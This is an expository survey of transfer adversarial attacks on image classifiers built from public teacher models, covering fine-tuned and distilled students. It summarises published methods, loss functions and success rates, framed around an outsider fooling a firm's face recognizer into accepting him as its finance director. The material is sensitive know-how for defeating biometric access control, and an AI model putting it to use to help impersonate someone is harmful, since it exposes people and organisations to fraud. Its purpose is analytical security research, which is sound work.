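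## Students that start from the teacher's weights

If the outsider's altered picture and the finance director's photograph produce the same activations in the last frozen layer, the firm's student model must give both the same output. The outsider's success therefore depends on how closely he can match those activations and how many layers the firm has retrained.

### Matching another picture's internal values

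Wang and colleagues turned this idea into an optimisation problem. Write T_K(x) for the values that the teacher's layer K produces for a picture x. The attacker chooses a layer K, a source picture x_s to alter and a target picture x_t to imitate, and solves

min ‖T_K(x_s + δ) − T_K(x_t)‖₂, subject to d(x_s + δ, x_s) < P

Here d is the structural similarity score, which is 0 for identical pictures and rises towards 1 with visible distortion, and P is the perturbation budget on that scale. To enforce the budget, the attacker adds a penalty, λ · max(d − P, 0)², to the loss and sets λ high. One pair of pictures took 2,000 steps and about two minutes on a graphics card of the time.

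An exact match is rarely possible within the budget, so some mismatch r = T_K(x_s + δ) − T_K(x_t) remains. If only the last layer is new, the student's scores are W · T_K(x) + B, and the mismatch shifts them by W · r. Suppose the student gives the director's photograph a score m points higher for the director than for another employee j. The altered picture will also score higher for the director than for j if

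‖r‖₂ < m / ‖w_c − w_j‖₂

where w_c and w_j are the rows of W for the director and for j. The attacker can compute r on his own machine. The staff photographs affect only the right-hand side, which is the amount of mismatch the student tolerates. The attack also reproduces the student's mistakes. If the student takes the director's photograph for someone else, a close match will be taken for that person too.

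Wang and colleagues tested the attack on their student model, which recognizes 65 faces and was trained with 15 of its 16 layers frozen. They drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target pictures from a test set, so the two pictures often differed in gender or lighting. With P = 0.003, a level at which the researchers couldn't see the changes, the student misclassified 92.6% of the altered pictures as the target. The untargeted version, in which the attacker has photographs of five people and imitates whichever he can match most closely, succeeded every time.

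The attacker in this test had none of the student's training pictures, but his pictures came from the same collection. A website photograph of the director might be just as easy to match, but the student might recognise it by a smaller margin.

### Retraining more of the layers

Wang and colleagues also attacked students for three other tasks. For each task, they used the training method that gave the most accurate student.

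| Student's task | Teacher's task | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 irises | ImageNet | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | ImageNet | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ImageNet | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack did much worse when training had changed more of the copied layers. But the tasks and budgets differ between rows, and the flower student has a different architecture, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from retraining.

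Another test kept the student the same and varied the layer the attacker matched. On the face student, targeted success was at least 88.4% from layer 13 upwards but no more than about 1% at layer 10 and below. Early layers respond to lines and edges, and a small change can't give one face the edges of another. Retraining therefore changes the later layers and also forces an attacker who wants a layer copied exactly from the teacher to match an earlier one, which is harder. With the traffic-sign student, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one, and fell on either side.

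The firm may have too few photographs to protect its model by retraining more layers. With ninety photographs per person, a face student reached 75.85% accuracy when every layer was fine-tuned, compared with 98.55% when only the last layer was trained. With fifty photographs per person, freezing only the first 13 layers reduced accuracy to 19.1%, while training just the last layer gave 97.69%. A firm with ten photographs of each employee has even less data for retraining. For traffic signs, retraining more layers improved accuracy, from 62.51% with only a new last layer to 96.16% with the top six layers retrained.

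### Without a photograph of the target

An intruder may not know who works at the firm. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, assume that he has only the teacher, with no picture of any employee and no access to the student while he prepares. Their attack makes a single internal value extremely large. In VGG-Face, the last copied layer produces 4,096 values. The attacker starts from a blank image and adjusts its pixels until value i is close to 1,000 and all the others are zero or below, by minimising

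(T(x)ᵢ − 1000)² + 0.01 · Σ max(T(x)ₗ, 0)², summed over all l ≠ i

If the attacker succeeds, the student's score for each class is about 1,000 times the weight that its new layer gives to value i. If the two highest weights differ by only 0.01, the scores differ by 10, which the softmax turns into 99.995% confidence in a student with two classes. The attacker can't predict which employee the student will name, but this may not matter to an intruder who only needs to pass as one of them.

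Rezaei and Liu trained students to recognise between five and twenty people. Students trained on five people classified 87.8% of the crafted images as one of them with at least 99% confidence, and students trained on twenty did so for 79.2%. The five-person students did the same for 12.6% of photographs of random strangers, so most of the attack's success came from the crafting. Matching every person at least once took an average of 48 attempts with five people and 413 with twenty. An intruder therefore has a good chance of being accepted as someone on the first attempt, but needs many attempts to pass for a particular person.

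The attack puts no limit on how much an image can change, so these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The attack also depends on internal values far outside the normal range. The highest value Rezaei and Liu observed on ordinary faces was 47. When they aimed for 50 instead of 1,000, the success rate fell to 0.0007%, and at 200 it was only 0.27%. In the example with a weight difference of 0.01, a value of 47 would give the leading class only about 62% confidence.

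*Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that keeps the change small without requiring the student's labels. The attacker has the complete teacher, including its original classification layer, and runs PGD on it to push the picture towards a class other than the teacher's top prediction. None of the teacher's classes has to describe the picture, because the aim is only to disturb features that the teacher uses to tell things apart. The attacker hopes that the student uses them too.

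The student in the test was an ImageNet network with a new last layer for CIFAR-10. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack raised the student's error rate from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, about half the increase that the attack caused. Targeting a class to which the teacher already assigned a high probability worked better than targeting one with a low probability.

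This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose attacks on the teacher's output fooled students less than 0.3% of the time. They blamed the new classification layer, but their choice of attack probably contributed too. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and such perturbations transfer poorly even between models with the same classes, whereas PGD uses the whole perturbation budget. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) suggests that attacks on the output might transfer because each output of a fine-tuned model may be roughly a weighted sum of the original model's outputs. A large disturbance of the teacher's scores would then usually disturb the student's as well.

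The attacker doesn't need the classification layer, either. In another experiment between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks, *Headless Horseman* compared ordinary PGD with an attack that ignored the surrogate's last layer and used the distance between a picture's internal values and the average values for each class. With a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD reduced the target's accuracy to 11.0%, and the attack without the last layer reduced it to 10.6%. The second attack needs labelled pictures from the target's classes to compute the averages.

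### One perturbation for many students

An attacker can also prepare before the student exists. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that he adds to every picture, so he doesn't need the picture in advance. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed such patterns for students whose owners fine-tune every layer. They measured how far each layer's weights moved during fine-tuning and found that the earliest layers moved least. Their attack therefore looks for the pattern that most increases the first layer's output:

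max E[‖T₁(x + δ)‖²], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05

E is the average over pictures from the teacher's training set, and the budget is about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. The strongest version also uses artificial noise images of varying brightness and contrast, so that the pattern doesn't fit the training set too closely. The extra activity in the first layer masks the features that later layers use.

Ban and Dong fine-tuned three teachers on ten tasks each. The average error rate under attack was 72.2% for students of a ResNet-101, 77.8% for those of a ResNet-50 and 95.3% for those of a vision transformer. These rates cover the whole test set, including pictures the student would have got wrong without the attack. Error rates also varied widely between students of the same teacher, ranging from 11% to 95% for the ResNet-101.

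One standard universal attack on the ResNet-101 teacher caused errors on 94.6% of ImageNet pictures, but on only 59.4% of pictures across the ten student tasks. The basic version of the first-layer attack did worse on ImageNet (37.4%) but better on the student tasks (67.0%). Ban and Dong found that the gradients computed on successive pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for the first-layer attack and below 0.001 for the standard one. A gradient direction that hardly depends on the picture is more likely to produce a pattern that works on unfamiliar pictures.

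That attacker still needs the teacher's training pictures. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement too, by letting the attacker use unrelated pictures. It attacks teachers trained by fourteen self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels. Such a teacher outputs a list of features instead of class scores. A generator network produces one pattern that moves each picture's features away from their original position and alters the picture's fine texture, because image classifiers rely heavily on texture.

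In the hardest test for the attacker, the attacker, the teacher and the student all used different datasets. Zhou and colleagues crafted patterns on CIFAR-10 pictures for ImageNet teachers, with an L∞ limit of 10/255. Their attack succeeded 45% to 68% of the time against students that classify everyday objects from the STL10 dataset, and 64% to 82% of the time against students that recognise German traffic signs. On six of the teachers with STL10 students, it averaged 56%, while the best version of the first-layer attack averaged 42% using the same unrelated pictures. Better knowledge of the data therefore still helps, even when the attacker has the right teacher.

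Zhou and colleagues also tried a visible patch that covers 3% of the picture, in the bottom right corner. It succeeded more than 80% of the time in most settings. A patch would suit an attack on a real camera better than a faint pattern over the whole scene, but they tested it only on image files.

### Choosing the layer picture by picture

A pattern made for one particular picture can be much more effective than a universal one. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, assume an attacker who has the teacher and the picture he wants the student to get wrong. They studied vision transformers, which represent each patch of a picture by a list of values called a token. The attack makes the tokens of the altered picture as different as possible from those of the original, by minimising their average cosine similarity at layer k:

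(1/n) · Σ cos(T_k(x)ₜ, T_k(x + δ)ₜ), summed over the n tokens t

The attacker can compute this similarity without the student, and it turned out to be a good guide to success. The lower it fell in the teacher, the more often the student made a mistake, whichever layer the attacker had chosen. This provides a way to find the best layers:

1. Attack the first layer for three steps. If the similarity falls below 0.25, stop.
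2. Otherwise, attack all layers from a third of the way up to the top at once.
3. Pick the four layers where the similarity fell most, and attack those again from the start.

Which layers were most vulnerable depended on how the teacher had been trained. The first three layers were most vulnerable in a teacher trained with MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of a picture. The middle layers were most vulnerable in one trained with DINO, which learns to give similar features to different views of a picture, and layers near the top were most vulnerable in one trained on labels. This explains why Ban and Dong's first-layer attack caused an average error rate of 94.7% in students of the MAE teacher but only 23.0% in students of the DINO teacher.

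Zheng and colleagues fully fine-tuned all three teachers on ten tasks. Under attack with an L∞ budget of 10/255, the students' error rate averaged 93.1%. Zheng and colleagues also tested LoRA and AdaptFormer, which freeze the teacher's weights and train small added modules, and found average error rates of 95.2% and 95.3%. They conclude that these methods leave students more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does. The averages only weakly support this, because nearly all of the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA comes from two of the ten tasks with the DINO teacher. With the label-trained teacher, both LoRA and AdaptFormer gave slightly lower error rates than full fine-tuning.

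The attack also harmed students trained for tasks other than classifying whole pictures. One that labels each pixel by the object it belongs to scored 48.1 on clean pictures and 15.5 under attack, where 100 means perfect overlap with the correct labels.

### What the private data would add

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured what an attacker would gain from knowing more about the student's training. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public teachers, which they call backbones, varying the dataset, the number of new layers added on top, and whether training changed the whole network or only those layers. They then attacked each classifier with adversarial examples crafted on other classifiers from the same teacher, called surrogates, in about 20,000 pairs. A surrogate trained on a different dataset from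 the target, for example, represents an attacker who doesn't know the target's dataset.

The attacks weakened most when the attacker was wrong about whether the owner had trained the whole network. Being wrong about the dataset weakened them less, and the number of new layers hardly mattered. Attacks from surrogates were much weaker on targets whose owner had trained the whole network, whatever else the attacker knew.

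Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a simple attack on the teacher alone. It uses PGD to turn the teacher's feature vector for the altered picture away from the original one, by maximising

1 − cos(T(x), T(x + δ))

On average, attacking the teacher directly was more effective than almost all the attacks from surrogates and came close to white-box success. An attacker who wrongly guesses how the firm trained its student may therefore do worse than one who attacks the teacher. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the attack beats a strong query-based one, but they allowed the query-based attack only ten queries per image. They say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

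A final experiment compared an attacker who has only the teacher's weights with one who knows everything about the student's training except the resulting weights. The second attacker was simulated with pairs of classifiers trained from one ResNet-50 with the same data and settings, except for batch size. One classifier in each pair was the surrogate and the other was the target. On average, the attack that used only the teacher's weights did at least as well.

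However, both classifiers in each pair came from the same teacher, so the surrogate also contained a modified version of the teacher's weights. Comparing the unmodified teacher with this near copy of the student suggests that the firm's data and settings would add little for an attacker who already has the teacher. The comparison doesn't measure how well he would do with the firm's data but without the teacher.

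### Choosing the answer for any student

Most of the attacks since 2018 settle for any wrong answer. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, went back to imitating a chosen picture, which they call the threat image. Instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every pair of pictures, they train a single generator, whose perturbation for a picture x is G(x). Its training minimises

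2 · ‖T(x + G(x)) − T(x_t)‖₂ + ‖G(x)‖₂

where x_t is the threat image. The first term draws the features of every picture towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the perturbation small. The attacker needs the teacher, one threat image and a collection of pictures to train the generator, which can be unrelated to the student's task.

The attack succeeds if the student gives the altered picture the same class as the threat image. An attacker who doesn't know the student's classes can therefore push all pictures into one class without knowing which class it is. If the threat image were a photograph of the finance director, the attacker would know that the class was the finance director's.

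Lei and colleagues attacked ten self-supervised teachers, all trained on CIFAR-10, and students that used them with frozen weights. Animals10 is a collection of animal photographs in ten classes. The rates are averages over the ten teachers:

| Generator trained on | CIFAR-10 student | STL10 student | Animals10 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
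| Animals10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

Training the generator on unfamiliar pictures made the most difference for the Animals10 students. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, its success rate against them ranged from 21% to 98%, depending on the teacher. Lei and colleagues don't report the perturbation budget, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those of other attacks. Using a single pattern for all pictures was much less effective, with averages between 9% and 76% where the generator reached almost 100%. Moving a picture to a particular place in the teacher's features takes a different change for each picture, while moving it away from where it started is much easier.

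### How much depends on having the right teacher

Some of this success might have occurred with any teacher. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the untargeted attack on the iris student worked almost every time, even when the attacker matched the wrong layer. They found that this student was very sensitive to noise. Dropping 2% of the pixels at random reduced its accuracy from 88% to 52%.

Lei and colleagues provide a better comparison, having trained generators on four of their teachers and tried each one on students of eight other teachers. Each generator succeeded 100% of the time on students of its own teacher. On students of the other teachers, the success rate averaged 73% and ranged from 4% to nearly 100%. Zhou and colleagues also report that their patterns work across teachers. An attacker who picks the wrong public model may therefore still do well, but much less reliably.

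The teachers in that comparison had the same architecture and were all trained on CIFAR-10, so they were more similar to one another than unrelated models would be. The shared weights could therefore contribute more than the gap between 73% and 100%. A model trained from scratch on the student's data would be a cleaner control.

### Where the attacks fail

None of these attacks requires the attacker to query the student while crafting the perturbation, but they differ in what else they require and in which students they were tested on.

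| Attack | Needed besides the teacher | Budget | Training of the copied layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a target picture (2018) | Picture to alter, picture of the target | Structural similarity score of 0.001 to 0.01 | From none to all layers |
| One extreme internal value (2019) | Nothing | No limit | Mostly none |
| Pushing towards the teacher's own classes (2020) | Picture to alter | 8/255 | None |
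| Universal first-layer pattern (2022) | Teacher's training pictures | 0.05 | All layers |
| Universal pattern from a generator (2023) | Unrelated pictures | 10/255 | Mostly none |
| Most vulnerable layers of a transformer (2024) | Picture to alter | 10/255 | All layers, or small added modules |
| Generator with a threat image (2026) | Unrelated pictures, threat image | Not stated | Mostly none |

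Attack success varies widely among fully fine-tuned students. "Fully fine-tuned" means only that every weight was free to change, so such a student can remain almost identical to its teacher. Wang and colleagues found that 98.9% of targeted attacks failed against their flower student, but 87.4% succeeded against another fully fine-tuned student. They trained the second student by following a tutorial for the PyTorch library, with 25 passes through the data and a very low learning rate, and they suspect that its weights barely changed. It also had only two classes, ants and bees, so any error counted as a targeted success. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the whole student on STL10, and average attack success stayed above 99% for five of six teachers. They too believe that the weights changed little.

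The attacker's goal explains another part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues only needed to move a picture's features away from where they started, which is still possible when the student's features have shifted. Wang and colleagues had to move the features to a particular point, and even their untargeted attack steered towards one of five pictures.

More training doesn't always help the defender. Ban and Dong followed one student through fine-tuning on STL10. It classified 55.0% of the attacked pictures correctly after five passes through the data but only 29.0% after nineteen, while its accuracy on clean pictures rose by 1.6 percentage points over the same period. Their attack aims at the first layer, which fine-tuning changes least, so further training was unlikely to remove the weakness. They don't explain why it made the student more vulnerable.

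Having a task very different from the teacher's protects some students. Zheng and colleagues had their poorest result with the DINO teacher on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the fully fine-tuned student's error rate was only 37.1%. But with the same teacher and task, the error rate was 78.0% for the LoRA student and 90.3% for the AdaptFormer student. The attack can evidently work on house numbers, so the more likely explanation is that full fine-tuning changes the teacher's features more when the task is distant. In the study by Arakelyan and colleagues, attacks from surrogates were also weaker on the two specialised datasets, pet breeds and flowers. The firm can't count on this protection, because its task is so close to the teacher's.

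A smaller perturbation budget weakens every attack that has one. When *Headless Horseman* reduced the budget of its attack between separately trained networks from 8/255 to 1/255, the target network's accuracy rose from 10.6% to 85.1%. A small budget also limits which layer an attacker can use to imitate a target image. On the face student, the attacker could match the values just below the new layer without visibly changing the image, but could not match the values five layers further down. The layers that are easiest to match are the ones an owner with enough data would retrain first.

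## Students that learn to imitate the teacher's outputs

If the firm distils the public face recogniser into a smaller network that starts from random weights, an outsider who downloads the teacher no longer has an exact copy of any of the student's layers. He can still alter his picture x until the teacher's outputs match its outputs for a photograph x_t of the finance director, but the student may respond differently.

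Let T(x) be the teacher's outputs, S(x) the student's outputs before the added layer that maps them to names, and e(x) = S(x) − T(x) the error in the imitation. Then

S(x + δ) − S(x_t) = [T(x + δ) − T(x_t)] + [e(x + δ) − e(x_t)]

The attacker can make the first bracket small on his own machine. Distillation makes e small on the staff photographs, and probably on other ordinary pictures of the same people. But the firm never trained the student on altered pictures, so e(x + δ) may be large. The attack therefore depends on how closely the student imitates the teacher on those pictures.

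### Attacking the teacher and testing its students

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether images that fool a teacher also fool students that imitate it. They compared each distilled ImageNet classifier with an independent model of the same architecture, and distilled in three ways:

- Output matching: the student reproduces the teacher's class probabilities, at a temperature of 4.
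- Feature matching: the student reproduces the values of one internal layer of the teacher, usually near the middle.
- Contrastive distillation: the student's features for a picture should resemble the teacher's features for the same picture and differ from its features for pictures of other classes.

All the students learned from the correct labels as well.

The researchers altered 5,000 random test images using five gradient-sign steps computed on the teacher. About 85% of the altered images fooled the teacher, and the researchers tested the other models only on those. With a ResNet50 teacher, 44.2% of these images fooled an independent ResNet18, and 48% to 52% fooled the distilled ResNet18s. The teacher's rate on these images is 100% by selection, so distillation closed only 7% to 14% of the gap between the independent model and the teacher. VGG11 and ResNet18 students of a VGG19 teacher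 showed the same pattern.

The distilled VGG11 students' extra vulnerability was specific to their teacher's adversarial examples. When Ojha and colleagues attacked the students with images crafted on a ResNet18 that wasn't their teacher, the images fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. The extra vulnerability also appeared in ResNet18 students that distillation hadn't made more accurate. Their accuracy was between 69.2% and 70.1%, compared with 70.0% for the independent model.

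The effect disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student was a ResNet18, a convolutional network. Images crafted on the transformer fooled the distilled students no more often than the independent one. Distillation from a ResNet50 made a ResNet18's internal representations more similar to the teacher's throughout the network, while distillation from another transformer changed little except at the output. This may explain why the effect disappeared, since two networks of very different design can apparently give similar answers on ordinary pictures without processing them in similar ways.

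On CIFAR-100, the gain from distillation was larger for some pairs. The table gives the share of the teacher's adversarial examples that fooled each student:

| Teacher and student | Independent | Output matching | Feature matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, ShuffleNet | 31.2% | 48.6% | 62.6% | 49.4% |
| VGG13, VGG8 | 42.4% | 51.9% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| ResNet50, MobileNetV2 | 36.6% | 43.3% | 43.9% | 46.1% |

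In all these tests, the teacher and both kinds of student trained on the same dataset, so the comparison isolates the effect of distillation but doesn't measure transfer to a student trained on data the attacker never sees. The independent model's rate would probably be lower with different data, since networks that share no training images also share fewer adversarial examples. The distilled students' rate might also fall, or training on the teacher's outputs might prevent that.

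In the output-matching runs on ImageNet, the loss weighted the correct labels at least as heavily as the teacher's probabilities. The firm's student imitates its teacher without such labels, so it depends more on the teacher.

### Why imitation can copy a decision boundary

Ojha and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A label tells a student only which side of a decision boundary an example belongs on, whereas the teacher's probabilities also indicate how far the example is from the teacher's boundary. For a linear model with two classes, labelled 1 and −1, an independent student has to satisfy

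yᵢ · (w · xᵢ + b) > 0

for each training example xᵢ, and many choices of w and b will do. A distilled student has to reproduce the teacher's scores exactly:

w · xᵢ + b = w_T · xᵢ + b_T

With m features, m + 1 examples in general position leave only one solution, which is the teacher's own weights and bias.

The four-feature teacher described earlier had weights (3, −2, 1, 1) and no bias. Its scores on any four linearly independent inputs determine all four weights. A student that matches those scores is identical to the teacher, so the attacker doesn't need to know which inputs the student's owner used.

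A photograph has far more pixel values than the firm has photographs, so the scores no longer determine every weight. Suppose a linear student without a bias starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent until it matches the teacher's scores. Its weights are then Pw_T, the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space that the training inputs span. The gradient alignment between the two models is

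cos(w_S, w_T) = ‖Pw_T‖₂ / ‖w_T‖₂

If the third and fourth features are zero in every training input, the student learns the weights (3, −2, 0, 0), and the alignment is √(13/15), or 0.93. If only the third and fourth features vary, it learns (0, 0, 1, 1), and the alignment drops to 0.37. The private data determine how much of the teacher the student copies, but they can't make the alignment negative.

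No such guarantee exists for deep networks, so Ojha and colleagues measured the overlap directly. They trained a teacher on three versions of MNIST: the original digits, digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs. The students trained only on the original digits. To compare two networks, the researchers picked three images, took the plane through them in pixel space, and calculated how much the networks' predictions overlapped on it. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and each figure is an average over 50 planes.

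| Images used for the plane | Independent | Output matching | Feature matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Patches of photographs | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Distillation made almost no difference on the original digits because the independent student already agreed with the teacher. The gains came on the two kinds of image missing from the students' training data.

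A test with recoloured ImageNet pictures supports the same conclusion. A teacher trained on random colour changes gave a picture and its recoloured version the same label 92.5% of the time. An output-matching student did so 82.1% of the time and an independent student 71.3%, although neither had trained on recoloured pictures. Students of a teacher without the colour training scored considerably lower than those of the colour-trained teacher. A student can therefore learn how its teacher responds to a change that the student never saw in training. In the same way, a student may also acquire some of its teacher's resistance to attacks.

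### How little may pass from teacher to student

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, are more sceptical. They trained over 4,000 models and compared each distilled student with two controls: an independent model, and a model distilled in the same way from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. They counted knowledge as transferred only if, on most of four measures, the student's outputs were significantly closer to the teacher's than those of both controls.

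By this standard, a ResNet18 learned almost nothing specific from a ResNet50 on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The distilled student disagreed with its teacher on 49.7% of test images, compared with 49.8% for the independent model. On ImageNet, distillation reduced disagreement from 26.4% to 23.5%, but the result met the standard only when the teacher's outputs had 90% of the weight in the loss. In many experiments, the fake teacher produced the most accurate students. Much of the usual benefit of distillation may therefore come from discouraging overconfident answers.

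The gradient of the distillation loss helps to explain why so little transferred. At a temperature of 1, its derivative with respect to the student's raw score for class k is

qₖ − w · yₖ − (1 − w) · pₖ

where q and p are the student's and teacher's probabilities, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the labels. If the teacher fits its training images almost perfectly, p is nearly equal to y, and the expression reduces to qₖ − yₖ. The student then learns about the same thing as it would without a teacher. The TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its outputs on them contained little besides the labels.

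Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained ResNet50 teachers on randomly distorted images, which reduced their training accuracy to about 84%. Students of the same architecture disagreed with one of these teachers on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for independent models. With the original teacher, the figures were 15.1% and 15.3%. Most of the extra agreement was on images that the teacher got wrong. The test images were unaltered, so this result doesn't show whether students also copy a teacher's mistakes on adversarial examples.

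The outsider may do better than these results suggest, because a teacher that has memorised its own training images hasn't memorised the firm's. When the teacher is shown an employee's face, it spreads its probabilities over many of the 2,622 people it was trained to recognise, and the student has to learn that whole pattern. Training on the firm's images could therefore make the student inherit more from the teacher than distillation on images the teacher already fits perfectly.

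How often a student agrees with its teacher on ordinary images is also a poor guide to whether they share vulnerabilities. Ojha and colleagues likewise found that distillation hardly increased agreement on ImageNet test images, yet the teacher's adversarial examples fooled their distilled students more often. Both studies suggest that distillation has a small average effect on large image classifiers.

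### Adversarial examples that single out students

A small average effect could hide a few adversarial examples that work on nearly every student. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, searched for such cases. They call an example conferrable if it makes a teacher's students give the same wrong label t as the teacher, while independent models don't. Its score is

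C(x, t) = p_students · (1 − p_independent)

where each p is the share of that group's models that answer t. The score is 1 if the example fools every student and no independent model, and 0 if it fools no students or all the independent models.

The search starts from an ordinary picture and works as follows:

1. Train 18 students on the teacher's answers and 18 independent models on the correct labels.
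2. Combine the average outputs of the two groups into a single score for each class that has a gradient.
3. Perturb the picture to raise this score for one class, while also changing the teacher's answer and keeping the students' answers close to it.
4. Keep the result only if its conferrability score on these models is at least 0.95.

The examples were much less effective at fooling only students when tested on models that hadn't been used to find them. For a CIFAR-10 teacher and a perturbation budget of 0.01, they produced the teacher's wrong label in students 85% of the time and in independent models 42% of the time. With a budget of 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. (The study doesn't state the norm, but the method limits the perturbation in the same way as PGD.) Larger perturbations fooled more students but distinguished them less well from independent models.

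The rates for independent models are far above the 10% expected from guessing. Two likely reasons, according to Lukas and colleagues, are that many of the examples caused a picture to be mistaken for a similar class, such as a cat for a dog, and that the independent models had trained on the same dataset as the teacher.

The purpose of the method is to prove ownership. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model submits a set of these examples to the rival's model and counts how often the answers match its own model's wrong labels. With a budget of 0.025, the test identifies the rival's model as a copy if at least 75% match. With 100 examples, the test separated new students from independent models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen student scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so guessing gives 0.5.)

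An earlier method, IPGuard, reached only 0.63. It uses examples very close to the teacher's decision boundary, which transfer poorly even to students. These examples succeeded 17.6% of the time on students and 16.3% on independent models.

The most relevant test for an attacker without the student's data used CINIC, a dataset that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Students that learned from the teacher's outputs on CINIC gave the attacker's intended wrong labels more often than students that learned from its outputs on CIFAR-10, even though the CINIC students were about two percentage points less accurate. Independent models gave those labels much less often when trained on CINIC than when trained on CIFAR-10, so changing the data widened the gap between students and independent models. CINIC has the same classes as CIFAR-10 and overlaps with it, so this is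 a milder change than the one from the public model's 2,622 people to the firm's employees. Still, the result suggests that distillation can carry a weakness over to new images.

Students didn't inherit the weakness under every kind of training. When the student's owner trained it on adversarial examples from the start, the match rate fell to 15% at a budget of 0.025. The test also became unreliable when more than half of the student's labels were correct labels instead of the teacher's. It failed on students that started from an ImageNet model's weights and learned from the teacher's answers on CIFAR-10, though not on those that used CINIC. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the pretrained students that used CIFAR-10 learned the task too quickly to pick up the teacher's weaknesses.

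The outsider could use a simpler version of the search that leaves out the independent models, because he doesn't care whether his picture fools other systems too. He would train several small students on the public model's outputs for any faces he can find, then look for a perturbation that fools all of them. For students with copied weights, attacking the teacher directly usually worked better than attacking other students, but none of these studies made that comparison for distilled students.

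### Distilling a surrogate from the target

An attacker who can query the target can reverse the roles and distil a surrogate from it. Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, prove that a repeated version of this attack eventually succeeds under certain conditions. To attack a picture x, the attacker does the following:

1. Send a small set of pictures to the target and record its probabilities for all classes.
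2. Train a surrogate to reproduce those probabilities.
3. Use PGD on the surrogate to find adversarial versions of x.
4. Send these to the target. If it gives one of them the same wrong label as the surrogate, stop.
5. Otherwise, add them to the training set with the target's probabilities and return to step 2.

The proof uses the same imitation error as before, e = S − T, where S is now the surrogate and T the target. It requires that

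- the surrogate gives every picture queried so far the same label as the target, with probabilities within η/4 of the target's, for some small number η;
- near x, the error never changes by more than β per unit of distance, and the same β holds in every round;
- PGD finds an adversarial example for the surrogate in every round;
- the surrogate prefers its wrong label to the next most likely class by more than 2η.

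All the adversarial examples lie within a fixed distance of x, so eventually a new one, z′, falls within η/(4β) of an earlier one, z. The surrogate has trained on z, so its error there is less than η/4. Between z and z′, the error can grow by at most β · η/(4β) = η/4. The surrogate and target therefore differ by less than η/2 at z′, which is too little to change the most likely class, so the target gives z′ the surrogate's wrong label and the attack succeeds.

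The theorem puts no limit on the number of rounds. A picture has thousands of pixel values, and with so many dimensions, a vast number of examples can lie around x before any two are this close. The attacker also can't check the condition on β, because he can't compute the target's gradients. The theorem doesn't cover targets that return only a label.

Against a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, the attack needed an average of only 32.8 queries to find its first adversarial example using a small surrogate. That average counts only successful attacks, and the target's accuracy was just 82%. The small surrogate started with ten pictures, and the attack never succeeded when it started with five. Larger surrogates needed more data to imitate the target. A ResNet18 took 530 queries and a ResNet34 took 4,160.

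The outsider can't use this method, since by default he can't query the firm's model. In the proof, each failed attempt gives the Model Mimic attacker a training picture close to the ones he will try next, which keeps the error small on those pictures. The outsider lacks this assurance, because the firm trained its student on staff photographs, and the nearest of these may be far from his altered picture.

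In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) distilled two teachers, a public CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, into a ResNet-18 surrogate without querying the target, a GoogLeNet. With PGD, examples crafted on the surrogate fooled the GoogLeNet 95% of the time, compared with 96% for examples crafted on both teachers at once. Crafting 10,000 examples took 33 seconds on the surrogate and 201 seconds on the teachers. With a single gradient-sign step, the surrogate's examples succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the teachers'.

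The perturbations were large, with a root mean square size of about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, and all the models had learned the same task. The study has no ResNet-18 trained without teachers as a control. Demontis and colleagues found that small, simple models can be good surrogates on their own, so the results don't show that distillation helped.

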